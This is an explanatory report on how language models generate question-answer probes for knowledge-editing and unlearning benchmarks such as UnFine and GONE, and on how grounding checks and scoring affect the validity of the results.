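# Question-answer probes written by language models: how they are built, checked and scored, and when the resulting benchmarks are valid

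## What the probes measure, and the benchmark used as the running example

A question-answer probe is a short question with a known answer that researchers use to test whether a language model has learned a particular fact. People used to write these questions by hand, but researchers increasingly give another language model a trusted text and have it write several questions about the text, each with its answer. This makes it practical to write probes for thousands of texts, but someone has to check that the questions are fair and the scores are meaningful.

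The *reference answer* is the trusted text. An *atomic fact* is the smallest statement in it that can be true or false by itself. The sentence "Marie Curie and her husband Pierre discovered radium in 1898" contains at least three: that Marie Curie discovered radium, that Pierre took part, and that it happened in 1898. A *probe* is a question about one atomic fact, together with its expected answer. The *generator* is the model that writes the probes, and the *tested model* is the model whose knowledge they measure.

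Two lines of research rely heavily on probes. The first is *model editing*. A language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and it becomes outdated. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that still answers "Tokyo" when asked where the latest Olympics took place, although the right answer is now Paris. Retraining is expensive, so model editing changes some of the parameters directly so that the model stores a specified new fact. Early methods edited single facts in a rigid form, such as (Olympics, were held in, Paris). Newer ones try to write a whole passage of prose into the model. The reference answer is then the passage that the edited model should reproduce, or the target text.

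*Unlearning* does the opposite, changing a trained model so that it no longer holds specified facts, such as somebody's private details. The same probe can test both operations, but a right answer means success after editing and failure after unlearning.

The *validity* of a score is the degree to which it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, an edited model that reproduces a passage perfectly has mostly not learned the facts in it. Perfect reproduction is therefore excellent evidence that the model can reproduce the passage, but poor evidence that it knows those facts.

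### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

The clearest demonstration comes from UnFine, a benchmark for model editing published in *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026). One of the methods *FABLE* tested was UnKE, which *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had introduced for editing with free prose. UnKE starts from a general question and the passage that should answer it. It first searches for a change to the model's internal state, at the last token (word or word piece) of the question, that makes the model likely to output the passage. It then adjusts the weights of one early layer until the question alone produces the changed state, with penalties for disturbing how the model handles other text.

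On Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, this works very well by the usual standard. When asked the general question, the edited model returns the passage almost word for word, with a ROUGE-L of 93.39 out of 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, relative to their length. Wang and colleagues then asked the same edited models short questions about single facts in the passages, and the hit rate was 20.55%. Hit rate is the percentage of key phrases, the minimal factual pieces of the expected answers, that appear verbatim in the model's output.

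In one of their cases, the passage says that major ensembles, including the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra, have performed the work of the composer Kathy Saltzman. After editing with UnKE, Llama3-8B recites the passage, including the names of both orchestras. But when asked which renowned groups have performed her work, it replies only that she is a talented musician. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also recites the passage correctly, but answers the question by naming the Los Angeles Philharmonic and the Boston Pops.

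The scores of 93.39 and 20.55 are on different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. But Wang and colleagues also report a ROUGE-L score of 27.15 for the single-fact questions, and their most lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each word of the expected answer that appears in the right order, reaches 37.13. The gap therefore varies a little with the measure but stays large. The edit did have some effect, since the hit rate was 5.00 before editing.

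A model with the passage in front of it can answer nearly all of the questions, so bad questions are unlikely to explain low scores after editing. The evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' results on an older model, LLaMA2-7B. After editing with UnKE, the model reached a ROUGE-L of 98.73 on whole passages but a factual score of 42.49 on the short questions. When they instead left the parameters alone and put the passage into the prompt, the factual score was 94.60. They regard this second set-up as close to cheating because it edits nothing, but that doesn't make it less useful as a check on the questions.

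Another research group found a similar gap. In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied UnKE to Llama-3.1-8B and measured 89.7 for the passage and a hit rate of 16.7 for single facts. They told the model to answer directly and in at most 20 words, so rambling answers probably don't explain much of the low hit rate. However, all of these models have seven or eight billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the gap extends to much larger ones.

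There are two explanations, which are fairly compatible. Wang and colleagues think the edit mostly teaches the model to link the general question to the surface wording of the passage, without storing the individual facts lower in the network. Wu and colleagues' explanation concerns the training signal. Editing methods typically train the model to predict each word of the passage given all the correct words before it. Towards the end of a passage, the model has a lot of preceding text to use, so a new fact looks easy to predict even though the model has not learned it. They measured the prediction error before any editing and found that it falls towards the end of the passage. It still fell when they shuffled the sentences, so the fall is not just a result of writers putting the easy sentences last.

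A model can also answer questions about single facts from a passage it can't reproduce. After editing with MEMIT, an older method, Qwen2.5-7B failed to reproduce the Saltzman passage but named both orchestras correctly. One hand-picked case is weak evidence, but Wang and colleagues also trained a variant of their editing method on question-answer pairs without the passage stage, and it scored 9.13 on passages and 55.04 on single facts. With only one general question per text, that variant would have looked like a near-total failure and UnKE like a near-total success.

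### Where the idea came from

Splitting a text into atomic facts comes from research on models that make things up. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by language models into atomic facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. For ChatGPT, the share was 58%. Labeling each biography "accurate" or "inaccurate" would have hidden this mixture. FActScore starts from the model's output, so leaving out a fact has little effect on the score, whereas a probe starts from the reference answer and penalizes omissions.

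*TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), brought question sets written by a language model into unlearning research. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each one's life and books. Since the authors do not exist, no model could have learned about them in ordinary training. The researchers trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, applied unlearning methods to a small portion of the authors, and used questions to test what information remained in the model. In TOFU the pairs are themselves the source material, whereas UnFine's generator works from a separate passage.

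Later that year, *MUSE*, by Shi, Lee and colleagues, scored unlearned models separately on whether they could still continue a text verbatim and whether they could still answer questions about its content. This applies the same distinction between reciting and answering to unlearning. In editing research, Deng and colleagues used the FActScore measure in 2024 to score answers to short questions about each edited passage.

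### What UnFine consists of

UnFine has three parts, each extending a dataset that editing researchers already used. UnFine-UnKE extends UnKEBench, the benchmark that Deng and colleagues released with UnKE. UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ extend two subsets of AKEW, a 2024 benchmark for editing with realistic text. The facts in those subsets come from the older datasets CounterFact and MQuAKE. UnKEBench already had short question-answer pairs, which Wang and colleagues kept for UnFine-UnKE. The AKEW subsets had none, so Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five for each passage.

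GPT-4o also extracted the key phrases from the expected answers in all three parts. For example, "City council member and state representative" yields two phrases, one for each post.

The scores in the table are for Llama3-8B, before editing and after editing with UnKE.

| Part | Dataset it extends | Generator of the pairs | Passage ROUGE-L after editing | Hit rate before editing | Hit rate after editing |
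|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnFine-UnKE | UnKEBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.39 | 5.00 | 20.55 |
| UnFine-CF | AKEW (CounterFact) | GPT-4o | 97.02 | 20.22 | 32.64 |
| UnFine-MQ | AKEW (MQuAKE) | GPT-4o | 95.18 | 25.88 | 37.36 |

The pairs in UnFine-UnKE are thus older than the benchmark and come from a weaker generator. Deng and colleagues wanted passages whose content no model had already learned, so they took 1,000 counterfactual texts from ConflictQA, a collection that contrasts texts with what models have memorized. For each text, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a general question, a paraphrase of that question, and a set of short questions with answers. Answers could have at most 15 tokens, and the entities in questions and answers had to occur in the passage. If a set broke a rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated it again.

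Deng and colleagues give no fixed number of pairs per passage. The worked example in their prompt, about a politician named George Rankin, has four: how long he has been in politics, which posts he has held, which causes he has supported, and his occupation. A record that Jiang and colleagues reprint has five. Wu and colleagues report results by question position, with up to seven questions for UnFine-UnKE and up to five for the other two parts. The number therefore varies by passage, and an average over UnFine-UnKE may give some passages more weight than others, depending on how it is computed.

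The reprinted record is slightly worrying. It concerns how animals perceive colour and reads like ordinary school biology, with nothing obviously counterfactual in it. One of its expected answers is 42 words long, despite the limit of 15 tokens. A single record is little evidence about the other 999, but anyone who plans to rely on a benchmark should check the file as well as the paper.

The AKEW passages are peculiar in a different way, because they include well-known true facts alongside the new one. This probably explains much of the difference in the "before editing" column. Jiang and colleagues also print an AKEW record, in which the new fact is that Wellington's twin city is Sheffield instead of Sydney, the dataset's original answer. The passage also correctly places Sheffield in South Yorkshire and Wellington on the North Island of New Zealand. Wu and colleagues list a UnFine-CF probe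 that asks which region Sheffield is in and expects the answer South Yorkshire, which a model may well give without any edit.

After editing, UnFine-MQ has the highest hit rate of the three parts, 37.36. The order reverses when the score before editing is subtracted, with gains of about 11.5 points on UnFine-MQ, 12.4 on UnFine-CF and 15.6 on UnFine-UnKE. The raw score is a reasonable measure of how many of these facts the model can retrieve. The gain is needed to estimate how many the edit added, but it is only a rough guide because an edit can also damage facts that the model held before.

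### Two designs with the same name

Researchers who report "several probes per fact" may have asked about different facts in one text, or about one fact several times, in different wordings or from different directions. An example prompt by Wang and colleagues contains both kinds of probe. For a sentence about the discovery of radium, it lists three questions: who discovered radium in 1898, which element Marie Curie discovered, and when the Curies discovered it. The first two cover the same fact from opposite directions, while the third covers another fact, the date.

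Questions about different facts show how much of a text the model can retrieve and which parts are missing. Wu and colleagues used this design to show that recall drops as the questions move through the passage. After editing with LoRA, a common lightweight training method, Qwen2.5-7B's answers covered 59.3% of the words in the expected answers at the first question and 24.2% at the seventh (the order of the questions only approximately follows the order of the facts). If each fact gets only one question, however, a wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact or merely that this particular wording failed to elicit it.

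Asking for one fact in several wordings tests whether the model can produce it however a user phrases the question. It doesn't test the rest of the text, so ten paraphrases of a question about Saltzman's orchestras would not show whether the model knows about her awards.

Published results show how far the two can diverge. Jiang and colleagues tested UnKE on UnKEBench with Llama3-8B and used ROUGE-L throughout. The score was 93.33 for the original general question, 78.42 for its paraphrase, and 37.87 for the short questions about single facts. (Wang and colleagues have 27.15 for that last figure, with the same method, model and underlying questions. Differences in prompting or in the exact variant of ROUGE-L might account for it, and it is a reason not to compare such scores across papers to the nearest point.)

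Wu and colleagues, who also tested plain training of a single weight matrix, give a sharper example. On UnFine-UnKE, Llama-3.1-8B then scored 100.0 on the original question and 96.6 on the paraphrase, but its hit rate on single facts was 34.8. Testing only with paraphrases would have made the edit look robust. On UnFine-CF, the same method with Qwen2.5-7B scored 100.0 on the original question but 28.4 on the paraphrase, so rewording alone was enough to disrupt the recitation. The 28.4 calls for some caution, because Jiang and colleagues found that even an unedited Llama3-8B scores much lower on the AKEW CounterFact paraphrases than on the original questions (5.52 against 15.74). This suggests that the paraphrases may ask for something slightly different.

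UnFine's hit rate follows the first design, since it comes from questions about different facts and the benchmark does not systematically test each fact in several phrasings. Only the general question about the whole passage is paraphrased, and UnFine-MQ has no paraphrases at all. A high hit rate on UnFine is therefore good evidence that an edited model can retrieve much of a passage in pieces, but weak evidence that it can do so however the questions are phrased.

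The second design matters more for unlearning because the claim is stronger: that no ordinary question will elicit the fact from the model. Failed wordings make this claim more plausible but cannot prove it, and a single wording that still elicits the fact refutes it.

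## Prompting a model to write the question-answer pairs

Many weaknesses of a probe set come from the instructions given to the generator, so the prompt is a good place to start when judging one. For UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one passage at a time, with a list of rules and a request for five question-answer pairs. They print the prompt in full, which is useful because the README for their released code covers downloading the data, editing a model and computing the scores, but not generating new probes.

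A short passage makes the rules easier to follow:

> Mira Kovan was born in Lund in 1961. She trained as a chemist, founded the Tarn Institute with her brother Elias in 1994, and left it after a dispute over funding.

The passage is invented, and so are Mira Kovan and her institute.

### UnFine's rules and the failures they prevent

The prompt opens by asking for questions about the "knowledge entities" in the passage, with those entities as the answers. This instruction keeps the generator away from vague questions such as "What is Mira Kovan known for?", which have many acceptable answers. It works well for names, places and dates, but less well for the "why" and "how" questions the prompt requests later, whose answers are usually reasons or methods.

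GPT-4o must write five pairs for every passage, which avoids the uneven weighting that a varying number can cause in UnFine-UnKE. But some passages contain more facts than others. The Mira Kovan passage contains about nine, so five single-fact questions leave some out. A passage with only three facts would force the generator to repeat questions or ask about trivia.

The questions should use different question words (what, when, where, why, how) and have answers that overlap as little as possible. Otherwise a generator can easily write "Where was Mira Kovan born?", "What is Mira Kovan's birthplace?" and "Which town does Mira Kovan come from?", which test one fact and count it three times. The instruction about overlapping answers probably helps more than the one about question words, since these three questions already start with different words, while five questions that all start with "What"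 can cover five different facts. Under the same rule, GPT-4o must avoid "Who" and "Whose", which makes it awkward to ask about Elias.

Yes/no questions are not allowed unless they are "highly informative". "Was Mira Kovan born in Lund?" contains the fact it tests, so a model that agrees with everything will get it right. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models stick to correct answers when misleading context surrounds the question, uses yes/no questions anyway. To estimate how well a model knows the topic around a fact, the researchers generated nine candidate questions per fact, six of them yes/no. A lucky guess matters less in their study than it would in UnFine, because they combine the results of nearly eight questions per fact, on average, while UnFine has five for a whole passage.

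Every entity in an answer has to appear in the passage, because the generator could otherwise answer from memory. That would be especially harmful with counterfactual passages. If a passage changed Wellington's twin city from Sydney to Sheffield and GPT-4o still gave Sydney as the answer, a successfully edited model would be scored as wrong.

This rule doesn't prevent wrong answers that appear in the passage, such as 1994 for the year of Mira Kovan's birth. It also covers only the answers, whereas UnKEBench's rules covered the entities in the questions as well. UnFine's prompt therefore allows "Where in Sweden was Mira Kovan born?", even though the passage doesn't mention Sweden and the hint makes the answer easier to guess.

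Answers can have at most 15 tokens, or roughly eleven English words. Without a limit, the generator might answer in full sentences, such as "Mira Kovan left the Tarn Institute after a dispute over funding", which mostly repeats the question. A tested model could then earn partial credit on a word-overlap measure by repeating the question. The limit also discourages answers that contain several facts, but it can't rule them out. For example, "Lund in 1961" contains two. The generator may also exceed a limit stated in its prompt, as the 42-word answer in UnKEBench shows.

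Finally, the questions must be clear, grammatical and worded as somebody would ask them in real life. They must not contain phrases such as "in the sentence" or "mentioned in the text", because the tested model cannot see the text and has to answer from its parameters alone. Asked "According to the text, when did the founder leave?", a chat model might reasonably ask for the text, and its reply would be scored as missing knowledge.

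A question can avoid every forbidden phrase and still be unanswerable without the passage, as with "When did she found the institute?" UnFine's prompt has no explicit rule against pronouns, although Wang and colleagues include one in a different prompt, which generates questions sentence by sentence. Xu and colleagues forbid both pronouns and generic roles such as "the author", and require the entity's name. They then use a second model call to check the result, so "Is the university old?" fails and "Is Harvard University old?" passes.

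Another model call also answers each question "blind", without any context, and the question is kept only if the answer matches the expected one. Gemini-2.5-Flash then checks the facts with a web search, and at least two of three human experts have to approve the question. The blind test is a good way to find ambiguous questions about established facts, but it would be unsuitable for UnFine, because it would throw out the questions about new or counterfactual information. A builder of an editing benchmark could run the same check with the passage in the prompt, but then a question that only makes sense next to the passage would pass.

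The output format carries a small risk because GPT-4o returns the questions and answers in separate lists. If one list is missing an entry, every later question is paired with the wrong answer. Comparing the lengths of the two lists catches this.

### Five probes for the invented passage

A generator that follows these rules, and also avoids pronouns, could write the following:

| Question | Expected answer |
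|---|---|
| Where was Mira Kovan born? | Lund |
| In what year was Mira Kovan born? | 1961 |
| What did Mira Kovan train as? | a chemist |
| In what year did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute? | 1994 |
| Why did Mira Kovan leave the Tarn Institute? | a dispute over funding |

Each question includes Mira Kovan's full name, and each answer is copied from the passage. "In what year" is safer than "When", because a model could correctly answer "When did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute?" with "after she trained as a chemist". The fifth answer is short and specific enough to check, though it is not really an entity.

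The last two questions have to mention the Tarn Institute to make sense, so they can't test whether the model knows its name. "What did Mira Kovan found in 1994?" would test the name, but it reveals the year. Using both questions is fine if the tested model sees each one in a fresh conversation, because in a single conversation each would reveal the answer to the other.

### Two meanings of entity consistency

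Wang and colleagues use "entity consistency" to mean that the entities in an answer must come from the passage. The term can also mean that names stay the same when a generator rewords a question. A probe set can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

The second requirement appears in the prompts that Xu and colleagues used to produce reworded question-answer pairs for training. In one prompt, the generator must first identify a single central fact, then write a given number of questions and answers that all express it, keeping the key answer entity in the same "surface form" (the same spelling and wording). Another allows more elaborate answers and different angles, but the generator must still keep names and dates exactly as they were and may not replace a key entity with a synonym.

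Suppose a generator writes three versions of a question about the co-founder of the Tarn Institute, from a passage that calls him "Elias" and "her brother" but never gives his surname. If the expected answers are "Elias", "her brother" and "Elias", a model that answers "Elias" every time would fail the second version under string matching, and its knowledge would look less stable than it is. If all three versions expect "Elias Kovan", the expected answers are consistent but don't come from the passage, and a correct answer of "Elias" would fail all three times.

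The same applies to names in the questions. If one version asks about "Mira Kovan" and another about "Dr Kovan", a drop in the score could come from the new sentence structure or from the new name. Holding the name fixed removes this ambiguity, but the test then no longer covers the aliases and abbreviations that real users use. To test those, a builder should probably write a separate set of probes in which only the name changes.

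### One call per passage

UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ use the simplest procedure, in which the generator receives the whole passage and returns all five pairs in one call. A set of 1,000 passages therefore needs only 1,000 calls. The generator can work out from context what "she" and "it" refer to, and it can avoid repeating a question because it writes all five together.

The main disadvantage is that the generator selects which facts are tested. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) warns that generating training examples without careful constraints and filters can lead to uniform output, factual errors and thin coverage of rarer content. Those problems seem just as likely when the questions are for a test. A generator might also concentrate on the beginning of a passage, where writers tend to put the most prominent facts. In editing research, this would make scores too high, because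 recall after an edit is often worst towards the end of the passage.

This report has only indirect evidence on whether models rely too heavily on the start of a passage when they write questions. *IntelliAsk* (2026) measured how much research questions about scientific papers, written by models and by human reviewers, relied on the introductory text. Questions from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on it relatively little and, like the humans' questions, drew more evenly on later sections. This suggests that strong generators need not have the problem, but it is weak evidence about how GPT-4o behaves on UnFine, because a passage in UnFine is far shorter than a paper and a factual probe is much simpler than a research question.

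Another weakness is that the generator writes each question and its answer together. If it misreads the passage, it may well write a wrong question and an answer that fits it.

### Sentence by sentence

Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate pipeline in the same paper, which they use to produce training material for their editing method. It works like this:

1. NLTK, a standard Python toolkit for processing language, splits the passage into sentences.
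2. A filter removes sentences with fewer than a set number of words, on the grounds that they contain too little information.
3. GPT-4o receives the paragraph and one of the remaining sentences, and writes questions that the sentence alone can answer. There is no fixed number. It should stop when it runs out of angles.
4. For each question, a separate call to GPT-4o writes an answer on the basis of the passage.
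5. The pipeline groups the pairs by sentence, keeps those whose answers come mainly from that sentence, and merges overlapping ones. If one answer contains another, the pair with the longer answer stays.
6. GPT-4o rewords each surviving question several times with the same answer, until there are five times as many pairs as there were before this step.

(The paper literally says that step 5 will "filter out" the pairs whose answers come from the sentence. This must mean that it selects them, since otherwise the pipeline would throw away the pairs it needs.)

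The main advantage is that each sufficiently long sentence gets its own questions, so the questions can't all be about the opening. The number of questions also varies with the content. In the Mira Kovan passage, the first sentence might yield two questions and the second four or five. A separate call writes the answer, so a badly worded question may get an answer from the wrong part of the passage, which makes the problem visible. But this check isn't independent, because GPT-4o writes both the question and the answer and could make the same mistake twice.

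For the Mira Kovan passage, the procedure takes up to 14 calls instead of one: two for the questions (one per sentence), six for the answers (one per question) and up to six for the rewordings. The added cost is small for a benchmark that researchers build once and use for years. The additional rules are a bigger concern, because each one can remove good probes.

For example, if the filter for short sentences required at least ten words, it would delete the eight-word sentence about Mira Kovan's birth, and the test would no longer cover the place and year of birth. Short sentences in biographies often contain a date or a place and little else.

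The merging rule is also a poor fit for testing. If GPT-4o answers one question with "Lund" and another with "Lund in 1961", the pipeline keeps the second pair and deletes the first, so a probe about two facts replaces a probe about one. This makes sense for Wang and colleagues, who want complete and varied training material, but somebody building a test should keep the shorter answer or split the longer one. The merging also works only within a sentence, so if a passage states a fact twice, both versions can remain.

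The prompt for step 3 instructs GPT-4o to avoid "Who", but the first question in its example answer is "Who discovered radium in 1898?". Models often imitate examples closely, so a builder should check that the examples follow the prompt's rules.

This method can't produce questions about facts that depend on more than one sentence. For example, "Roughly how old was Mira Kovan when she founded the Tarn Institute?" requires her year of birth from one sentence and the founding year from another. The problem grows when the source is a collection of documents, and Lenin and colleagues designed EmbGen partly to address it. Their generator first extracts entities with short descriptions from the whole collection, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. An algorithm then groups similar descriptions, and the generator writes questions from one group or from several groups together. Lenin and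 colleagues made these questions for training. On the most varied of their three collections, the trained model beat the strongest alternative by 12.5% or 88.9% in relative terms, depending on the amount of training text. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the questions would make good probes.

### From subject-relation-object triples

A triple is a fact in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Mira Kovan, place of birth, Lund). *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) builds an unlearning benchmark from triples in Wikidata, the structured database connected to Wikipedia, and ConceptNet, a collection of commonsense relations such as what an object is used for. It uses entities with at least 12 "sitelinks", which are linked pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so that ordinary models will probably know them.

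DeepSeek-V3 then turned the triples into probes, using a different prompt for each type of probe. In the basic prompt, it receives the triple and a description of the subject, and writes one question of at most 20 words. The prompt also provides the object of the triple as the expected answer. DeepSeek-V3 must copy this answer exactly, keep it out of the question, and make sure it is the only natural reply.

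Dahal and colleagues planned eight probes per fact. The examples in the table apply their types to Mira Kovan's place of birth.

| Type | Probes per fact | What it tests | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | The fact itself | Where was Mira Kovan born? (Lund) |
| Paraphrase | 2 | Other wordings | What is Mira Kovan's birthplace? (Lund) |
| Inverse | 1 | The fact in the other direction | Which co-founder of the Tarn Institute was born in Lund? (Mira Kovan) |
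| Two-hop | 2 | A chain of two facts | Where was the chemist who co-founded the Tarn Institute born? (Lund) |
| Three-hop | 1 | A chain of three facts | In which country was the chemist who co-founded the Tarn Institute born? (Sweden) |
| Retain | 1 | An unrelated fact that should survive | What did Mira Kovan train as? (a chemist) |

They wanted the same eight as fill-in-the-blank statements. For the retain probes, they required the two objects to be more than three links apart in the database and the relations to come from separate families. For example, if a model has to forget which award someone won, that person's place of birth is a suitable retain fact, but the place of the award ceremony is not.

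A filter then removed ambiguous questions and questions containing their own answer. Dahal and colleagues also discarded probes that the models could not answer before unlearning, because a wrong answer afterwards would not show that unlearning had worked. (An editing benchmark needs roughly the reverse, questions that the model cannot answer yet.) This left 1,034 questions and 832 fill-in-the-blank statements. The plan was to have one direct question and one three-hop question per fact, but the final set has 180 direct questions and only 63 with three hops. Some facts may have had no suitable chain, and some of the longer questions probably failed the checks.

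The strongest argument for this procedure is that the generator cannot invent an answer, because the builder knows in advance which fact each probe should test and which answer is correct. The generator can still write a bad question. The fixed question types also make the results easier to interpret. If a model fails the direct question but answers the inverse one correctly, the unlearning has worked in only one direction.

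Inverse questions are hard to write when many subjects share the same attribute. Dahal and colleagues describe the Wikidata relations as largely deterministic, which is true of a capital city and its country, but the relations also include citizenship, university and film director. Millions of people are citizens of France, so the inverse question has no unique answer unless the generator adds details from the description of the person. The model may then recognize the person from those details without using the fact about citizenship. The two-hop question in the table has a similar weakness, because it needs the word "chemist" to rule out Elias.

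Prose is harder to work from because the triples must first be extracted. *AKEW* (2024) used ChatGPT to extract every triple it could find in each text. A text about Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister also yielded triples with other basic details about him, and the researchers deliberately left the triples unfiltered to avoid losing valuable information. *Confess What You Know* (2026), which deals with unlearning, adds a step. GPT-4o extracts triples from what the target model has written about an entity, then splits them into smaller ones before writing questions. A probe set needs separate facts, so (Mira Kovan, born, Lund in 1961) would become two triples, one for her birthplace and one for her birth year.

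Extraction can also introduce errors that later steps may not detect. If a model wrongly extracts (Elias, trained as, chemist), the question writer has instructions to treat "chemist" as correct. Some facts also don't fit neatly into a triple. Mira Kovan's reason for leaving connects a person, an institute and a dispute, so it needs either an artificial subject such as "Mira Kovan's departure from the Tarn Institute" or several linked triples. An extractor could easily omit this fact, which would remove the most interesting of the five probes.

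*Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) forms an instruction for each edit from the word "Introduce" and the name of the edit's subject. MQuAKE consists of triples, which always have an explicit subject, so the researchers could read it from the data. UnKEBench has only passages, so they had Gemini summarize each one into a short topic phrase.

The facts in UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ also began as triples, but the prompt for UnFine's questions contains only the passage. The prompt doesn't identify the new fact, so all five questions about Wellington and Sheffield could concern ordinary geography. Adding the original triple to the prompt and requiring one question about it would fix this with almost no extra work. The other four questions could still come from the passage, ideally with a rule that spreads them over its sentences.

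## Checking by string matching that answers come from the source

A generator doesn't always follow its prompt, so the builder of a probe set has to check the probes it writes. The first thing to check is *grounding*, meaning that the reference answer supports each probe's expected answer. The method that takes the least compute is *string matching*, which compares two texts character by character or word by word without judging their meaning.

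Wang and colleagues report that they used string matching to verify that all answer content in the question-answer pairs GPT-4o wrote for UnFine-CF and UnFine-MQ comes from the target text. They describe this check in one sentence, without specifying the kind of match, how they treated capitals and punctuation, how many answers failed, or what they did with the failures. The README for their code doesn't describe the check either.

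A second string match compared the key phrases with the expected answers. The extraction prompt's example splits "Local and national news outlets" into "local news outlets" and "national news outlets". The first phrase skips the words "and national" and has a lowercase "l", so the second match must ignore case and allow gaps if it accepts this example. The check that answers come from the source may have used the same code, but that is a guess.

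Running several kinds of string match on the released pairs can narrow down which kind the check used. If some answers don't appear as one continuous string in their passages, the check can't have required that. If all of them do, the check may still have been looser, because GPT-4o may have copied its answers anyway.

### Three kinds of match

"All answer content comes from the text" could mean at least three things:

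1. Contiguous substring: the answer appears in the passage as one unbroken run of characters.
2. Words in order: every word of the answer appears in the passage in the same order, with gaps allowed.
3. All words present: every word of the answer appears somewhere in the passage, in any order.

Each definition is looser than the one before it, provided that the substring search respects word boundaries. (Otherwise it finds "mist" in "chemist".) The invented passage about Mira Kovan shows the differences:

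> Mira Kovan was born in Lund in 1961. She trained as a chemist, founded the Tarn Institute with her brother Elias in 1994, and left it after a dispute over funding.

| Question | Expected answer | Substring | Words in order | All words present | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Mira Kovan born? | Malmö | fails | fails | fails | no |
| When was she born? | 1994 | passes | passes | passes | no |
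| Where and when was Mira Kovan born? | Lund in 1994 | fails | passes | passes | no |
| Why did Mira Kovan leave the Tarn Institute? | a funding dispute | fails | fails | passes | yes |
| What did Mira Kovan do after training as a chemist? | founded the Tarn Institute in 1994 | fails | passes | passes | yes |
| In which country was Mira Kovan born? | Sweden | fails | fails | fails | yes |

The check is good at catching errors like "Malmö", which the generator took from memory or made up. The year 1994 is in the passage, so it passes every version of the check despite being wrong. "A funding dispute" is right but passes only the loosest version, because it reverses the order of the passage's words.

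The loosest version also accepts some bad answers. "Her brother left the Tarn Institute after a dispute over funding" uses only words from the passage but gets the person wrong. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which describes a system for showing the evidence behind AI output, reports that contradicted claims in a set of constructed examples had a higher average word-overlap score than supported ones (0.890 against 0.780). Changing a number, a date or a name can reverse a claim's meaning while leaving nearly all of its words in place. The examples were artificial, so the exact figures won't carry over to other data, but the system's developer now excludes the score from the main confidence value.

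The substring match is probably the best choice for short answers such as names and dates, because a generator can easily copy them exactly. It is too strict for "why" and "how" questions, so a builder should send answers that fail it to a further check instead of deleting them. None of the three versions suits answers that require inference, such as "Sweden". Wang and colleagues' separate pipeline for training questions allows answers that are "reasonably inferable" from a sentence, and string matching would wrongly reject some of those.

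### Normalising the two texts

Before matching, a program usually converts the answer and the source to a common form. Lower-casing is almost essential because generators tend to start an answer with a capital letter. It seldom does harm, although it erases the difference between "US" and "us". Stripping punctuation removes the full stop after an answer, but a rule that strips every punctuation mark also turns 1.5 into 15.

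Numbers and dates need their own rules, since "3,000", "3000" and "three thousand" are different strings. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a study of automatic scoring, gives the example of "8 September 2010" and "September 8, 2010". Even without the comma, neither is a substring of the other, because the day and month are in a different order. The loosest match would accept the pair, as would a program that recognizes dates.

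Reducing words to their stems lets "training as a chemist" match "trained as a chemist", but it also lets "her brothers" match "her brother", even though the passage mentions only one brother.

A builder can also use fuzzy matching, which accepts any text that is similar enough to the source. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source tool for generating benchmarks from documents, applies this to quotations instead of answers. The generator has to quote the parts of the source that support each answer. The tool scores each quotation from 0 to 1 by how many characters would have to change for it to match some part of the source, and fewer changes give a higher score. It keeps a question-answer pair if the average score of its quotations is above 0.85.

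Asking for quotations is a good idea because it lets the answer paraphrase the source. The answer can be "a funding dispute" if the quotation is "left it after a dispute over funding". However, small factual errors barely affect a fuzzy score. "Mira Kovan was born in Lund in 1964" differs from the passage in one character out of 35, so it scores about 0.97 despite the wrong year. Averaging can hide larger errors. Three quotations that score 1, 1 and 0.6 average 0.87, so the pair passes.

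The choice of threshold matters a great deal, and a builder has to make it by hand. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) used fuzzy matching on the titles of papers that models had cited. In an audit of 115 citations, 21% were invented but had passed at a threshold of 80%, so the paper raised the threshold to 90%.

### The check never looks at the question

All these versions compare the answer with the passage and don't use the question, so shuffling the questions would not change any result. If the list of answers slipped by one place, the answer key might give "1961" for "Where was Mira Kovan born?" and "a chemist" for "In what year was Mira Kovan born?", and every answer would still pass.

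String matching therefore can't detect a question that doesn't fit its answer, like the one that expects 1994 as a year of birth. It also misses ambiguous questions. If the expected answer to "Who founded the Tarn Institute?" is "Elias", that name is in the passage, but "Mira Kovan" would be just as correct. Underspecified questions such as "When was she born?" go undetected too.

People who build search systems have the same problem when they check whether a text contains the evidence for an answer. *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an answer can appear in a list or an unrelated biographical note that doesn't state the relation the question asks about. Conversely, a text can support an answer through a paraphrase or an alias. The researchers therefore had an annotator judge whether each text alone was enough to answer the question.

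### Four checks that include the question

A second model can answer each question from the passage alone, without seeing the expected answer. If a pair wrongly gives Mira Kovan's year of birth as 1994, the second model should answer 1961, and the mismatch reveals the error. *BioGraphletQA* (2026), a set of biomedical questions, used a variant in which a model first judged whether the question was coherent, then tried to answer it and compared its answer with the stored one. This check kept 45% of the pairs, or 119,856.

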